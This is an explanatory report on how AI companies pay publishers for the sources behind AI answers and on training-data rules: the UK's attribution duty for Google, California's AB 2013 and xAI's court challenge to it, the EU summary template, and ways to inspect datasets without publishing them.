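Some companies use retrieval to decide how much to pay publishers. ProRata, a startup founded by Bill Gross, runs a search service called Gist that uses only licensed content. A ProRata vice president told Newstex, a content distributor, that it shares half of Gist's revenue according to how much of each answer is based on claims in each publisher's material. If an answer earns $1 and four of its ten claims come from one magazine, the magazine might get 20 cents. This method pays publishers for supplying an answer's content, but matching claims to articles doesn't prove that the model needed those articles. ProRata has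 outlined the method, and Gross filed for a patent on it in January 2024, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

Perplexity's Comet Plus, announced in August 2025, is a $5 monthly subscription connected to the company's web browser. Publishers receive 80 percent of the revenue, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025). That is $4 a month per subscriber. Perplexity also set up a $42.5 million pool. According to Digiday's *How Perplexity's new revenue model works*, payments depend on visits to a publisher's site, citations in answers and use by Perplexity's AI assistant. The company's head of publisher partnerships indicated to Digiday that some of these count more than others, but gave no figures and said that the details would be "very specific to our partners", so outsiders can't calculate how much a publisher earns from a citation.

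Index, which the startup Parallel Web Systems launched in May 2026, tries to pay sources for how much they contribute rather than how often they are used. It covers AI agents, programs that may read hundreds of pages to complete a task. Parallel (2026) says it estimates each source's Shapley value, so a source that is hard to replace earns more than one that repeats information found elsewhere. Payment also depends on the value of the agent's work, which is a separate and perhaps harder estimate. Parallel's announcement doesn't explain how the company makes either estimate. Site owners can look up how often Parallel's agents use their pages, but this doesn't let them check the calculation. Fortune (2026), a paid participant in Index, calls it "difficult" to estimate which sources mattered most.

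The best-documented method is *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025), from university researchers who published both the algorithm and its code. It makes Shapley values easier to calculate by assuming that the value of a set of sources is the sum of its scores on each part of an answer, and that only the best source in the set counts for each part. Suppose part of an answer gives the moon's diameter, and one source scores 0.9 for that part and another scores 0.6. If the better source is added first, it contributes 0.9 and the other contributes nothing. If it is added second, it raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9, so it contributes 0.3. Averaging over the two orders gives the better source a Shapley value of 0.6 and the other 0.3.

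With this assumption, the software doesn't have to test every combination of sources. On three collections of questions, MaxShapley's results were about as good as exact Shapley values, and it used as little as a ninth of the resources of the best earlier methods. But the assumption may not suit answers that draw on sources that are useful only together. If one source gives the moon's diameter in miles and another explains how to convert miles to kilometers, counting only the better one would undervalue the pair.

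A company can also pay publishers without estimating their contributions. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, lets publishers charge an AI company a flat price each time its software fetches a page, whether or not the page affects an answer.

Payments for AI answers seem to vary widely so far. By September 2026, Google was paying about 100 publishers in a pilot program, according to *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026). The payments were less than 0.1 percent of advertising revenue for all but the larger sites, while one early participant received more than $1 million a year. These amounts may reflect a publisher's bargaining power as much as its contribution, so they are weak evidence of how much its work matters.

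ProRata, Comet Plus and Index all pay for material that a system uses when it answers a question or completes a task. If a model could give the moon's diameter from its training alone but fetched a web page anyway, the page's publisher could get the whole payment, while the authors whose work was used in training got nothing.

### The UK's attribution rule for Google

In the UK, Google now has a legal duty to credit publishers in its AI search results. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the country's competition regulator, imposed the duty on June 3, 2026. It had the power to do so because it had already designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) says Google must give publishers effective controls over how generative AI uses their search content and explain clearly how it uses that content.

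According to the British Copyright Council, the attribution rule requires Google to credit a publisher's material clearly when it appears in AI-generated results and to include a link that is easy to spot. Google must also give publishers data on how people engage with their material in these results. News publishers can keep their work out of AI Overviews and stop Google from using it to train or fine-tune its models.

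PPC Land reports that Google told the CMA it was technically feasible to let publishers control individual pages in general search, but that this would take the nine months allowed for implementation. Google had announced in March 2026 that it was developing a way for publishers to opt out of AI features in search. The CMA took this as a sign that the controls were unlikely to be very burdensome.

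Crediting a page in the results is much easier than tracing training data, because Google's own software retrieved the page. According to the British Copyright Council, the rule applies to publishers' material that appears in AI-generated results. If Google's model learned a fact from a newspaper during training and stated it without retrieving the article, Google would presumably not have to provide a link.

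## Training-data disclosure laws in California and the European Union

Laws in California and the European Union deal with training data, unlike the UK's rule for Google, but they require only disclosure. They address the part of the models' opacity that comes from secrecy. Ai2 publishes all the training text for its OLMo models, which shows that full disclosure is possible, but few commercial developers do the same.

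### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data on their own websites. The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022 and available to Californians, including free ones. It also applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's system. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no general exemption for small companies or for models that anyone can download.

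The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers 12 topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from a court order. Developers must give the datasets' sources or owners, approximate size and types of data. They must also say whether they bought or licensed the data, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, when they collected it, how they cleaned it and whether they used synthetic data. The law sets no penalty of its own, but according to a legislative analysis cited by Popular AI, the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

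The summaries that companies have published give little detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs and doesn't name any dataset, website or owner. OpenAI says it uses public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It also says that the datasets contain trillions of tokens, that copyright may protect some of the data, and that collection began in about 2018.

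Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the law's list more closely, with a numbered heading for each topic. But under "Sources and Owners of Datasets", the company lists only publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets, and says the proprietary ones include data it commissioned and text from other models. xAI, which develops the Grok models, also names only broad groups, according to Popular AI. Creators can learn from these summaries that a company might have used their work, but they probably already suspected that.

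### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked a federal court to block enforcement of the law while the case continued.

xAI mainly argued that forced publication would take its trade secrets without the payment that the US Constitution requires when the government takes private property. In California, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner tries to keep it secret. xAI said this applied to the sources and sizes of its datasets and to its methods of cleaning them. It gave the example of developers collecting legal texts. Most might use the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source could train a better model and keep that advantage until its rivals learned of the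 source.

xAI also argued that the law compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. It wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. Consumers, it said, care about how well a model performs and have little use for technical details about its data. Finally, it called the law too vague, because the legislature had not defined "dataset" or said how detailed a summary must be.

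Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction against California's training-data transparency law on March 4, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Bernal found that the law probably regulates only commercial speech, because it gives customers information about a product. California would then have to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Bernal thought a consumer might reasonably want to know whether a model had been trained on certain medical data.

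Bernal ruled against xAI but saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win on free speech, since further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. If California accepts vague summaries, it weakens the claim that the law exposes trade secrets, but it also makes it harder to show that the law helps anyone. For instance, the consumer Bernal described couldn't tell from OpenAI's California summary whether the company had used any particular medical data.

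xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company argued that Bernal had relied on speculation about what the state might later prove. California replied that the summaries contain factual information that helps people compare AI systems, and that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

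The court heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, and that the court had not published a decision by November 28. The law remains in force during the appeal. The appeal concerns only the temporary block, so a decision may not settle whether the law is constitutional. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends.

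### The EU's template

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, including large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and publish it by the time the model goes on the EU market. The summary covers every stage of training, but companies don't have to include documents that a chatbot retrieves when it answers a question.

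The form asks for different amounts of detail about different kinds of data.

| Kind of data | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
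| Websites the company crawled | The crawler's name, the dates, the types of site and the top 10 percent of domain names |
| User data | Which of the company's services it came from |
| Text or images from other models | The names of those models, if they are on the market |

A public dataset is "large" if it supplies more than 3 percent of all the material of its type that a company takes from public datasets. A company that takes 1 billion images from public datasets must name any dataset that supplied more than 30 million of them. If it took 25 million images from each of 40 datasets, it wouldn't have to name any.

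Companies list the top 10 percent of the domain names they crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

The Commission designed the form to protect trade secrets. Companies don't have to identify the publishers that license data to them or reveal the exact mix of sources. They report the total amount of each type of data only as one of three ranges, and the middle range for text is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

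The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the requirement began. The AI Office can order corrections, and fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office may check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether the company used a particular work.

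Few companies published summaries in the first months. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an extensive search found only five by January 12, 2026, none from a major developer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, four days before enforcement began.

A later example, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), shows how a company can complete the form without revealing much. The form clearly asks for domain names, but OpenAI lists kinds of website, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". OpenAI might defend this by citing the Commission's notice, which also mentions a "summarised narrative form". Asked whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders, OpenAI leaves "Yes" and "No" unticked, adds a third box,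 "Other", and describes "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. If the AI Office accepts such answers, the 10 percent rule will have little practical effect.

### An illustrator looking for a drawing

Suppose an illustrator posted a drawing on a personal website in 2021 and wants to know whether OpenAI trained on it. The company's two summaries contain some clues.

| | California summary | EU summary for GPT-6 Astra |
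|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All OpenAI's public systems | One model |
| Images | Included, with no separate figure | More than 1 billion |
| Datasets named | None | Common Crawl, for text |
| Websites named | None | None |
| Dates of collection | Since about 2018 | March 2013 to May 2026 for crawled material |

OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the 2013 date presumably refers to material that someone else collected, or to the age of the pages. Either way, OpenAI could have collected the drawing. The illustrator can search the public index of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, for the site. But OpenAI mentions Common Crawl only as a source of text and filters the data before training, so finding the site there would not show that OpenAI used the drawing.

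A complete list of the top 10 percent of domains would help the illustrator only if their site had supplied enough material to be on it. If the drawing was also on a large art-sharing site, that site's name might appear, but the illustrator still wouldn't know which of its pictures OpenAI had used. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they used material from a particular domain. That would get the illustrator closer to an answer.

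Neither law requires a searchable list of works. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced in February 2025, would have gone further by letting copyright owners sue for at least $1,000 per violation if they didn't receive a list of materials that the bill required. Wu (2025) reports in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* that an OpenAI lawyer told California lawmakers in December 2025 not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set.

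Even a searchable list of training data would not attribute individual outputs to specific works. It could show that the developer had trained an image generator on a particular drawing of a lighthouse, but not whether the generator needed that drawing to produce a similar one.

### The case for secrecy and the replies

xAI's main reason for withholding information is competition. According to Popular AI, the company told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from a policy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's data and copyrighted works as its own secret. This doesn't fully answer xAI, which cites a court decision that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. A list of 10,000 well-chosen websites could be valuable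 even if anyone can visit them. But xAI's argument is much weaker against telling one illustrator about one drawing, because that would reveal almost nothing to a rival.

Many developers also want secrecy because they see the contents of their training data as a source of legal risk, according to Hardinges and Bejan's article for Creative Commons. The Commission, by contrast, intends its summary partly to help rightsholders enforce their rights. Developers can reasonably worry about the cost of fighting weak claims, but the risk of facing strong ones is hardly a reason for the public to accept secrecy.

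Privacy is a good reason not to publish the training text itself. OpenAI says its data may contain personal information even after it takes steps to remove some. A summary wouldn't expose that information, and the European Commission expects summaries to help people exercise their data-protection rights. But AI researchers and two organizations warned in a brief supporting California that undisclosed data can conceal personal information and illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

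Developers also complain about the work involved. xAI says it would have to find and summarize information about the datasets behind every model it has released. The Commission lets companies with older models leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too hard to retrieve. For new models, the work depends largely on whether the developer kept good records when it collected the data.

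### Inspection without publication

A developer can keep detailed records without publishing them. xAI told the court that it protects its secrets by storing its datasets securely and giving employees access only to the datasets they need. A company with such controls could presumably give an outside inspector access too.

A court can issue a protective order that lets the parties in a lawsuit use confidential evidence while limiting who can see it and what they can do with it. xAI cites a 2024 order covering training data in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* as evidence that such data is a trade secret. But an order of this kind also shows that a court can protect a secret while letting the other side's lawyers and experts see it.

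In the illustrator's case, a court could appoint an expert to search the images on an offline computer at the developer's office. The expert would look for exact copies first, then look for resized or cropped copies using software that turns each image into a short list of numbers. At 1 kilobyte per image, the lists for 1 billion images would take up only 1 terabyte. The expert could then report whether the dataset contained the drawing, how many copies it held and where they came from, without revealing anything else about it.

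Suing to find out whether a developer used one drawing is expensive, so a trusted, independent organization could run the same search as a regular service. It would keep the index and tell creators whether the work they submit is in the dataset, perhaps with the web address where the developer found it. To prevent a rival from reconstructing the dataset by submitting millions of pictures, the organization could require evidence of ownership and limit the number of searches.

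Both arrangements depend on the developer handing over the right data. As one safeguard, the developer could give the inspector a digital fingerprint of the dataset before training. Changing even one picture would change the fingerprint, so the inspector could tell if the developer later deleted the lighthouse. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a second dataset that the developer never mentioned. To check for that, an inspector could rerun short stretches of training from saved checkpoints and see whether the declared data produced the next checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences.

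If the developer had also kept the other records needed for tracing, the inspector could try to estimate how much the drawing influenced a particular picture, but attribution decay could make that influence too small to detect.
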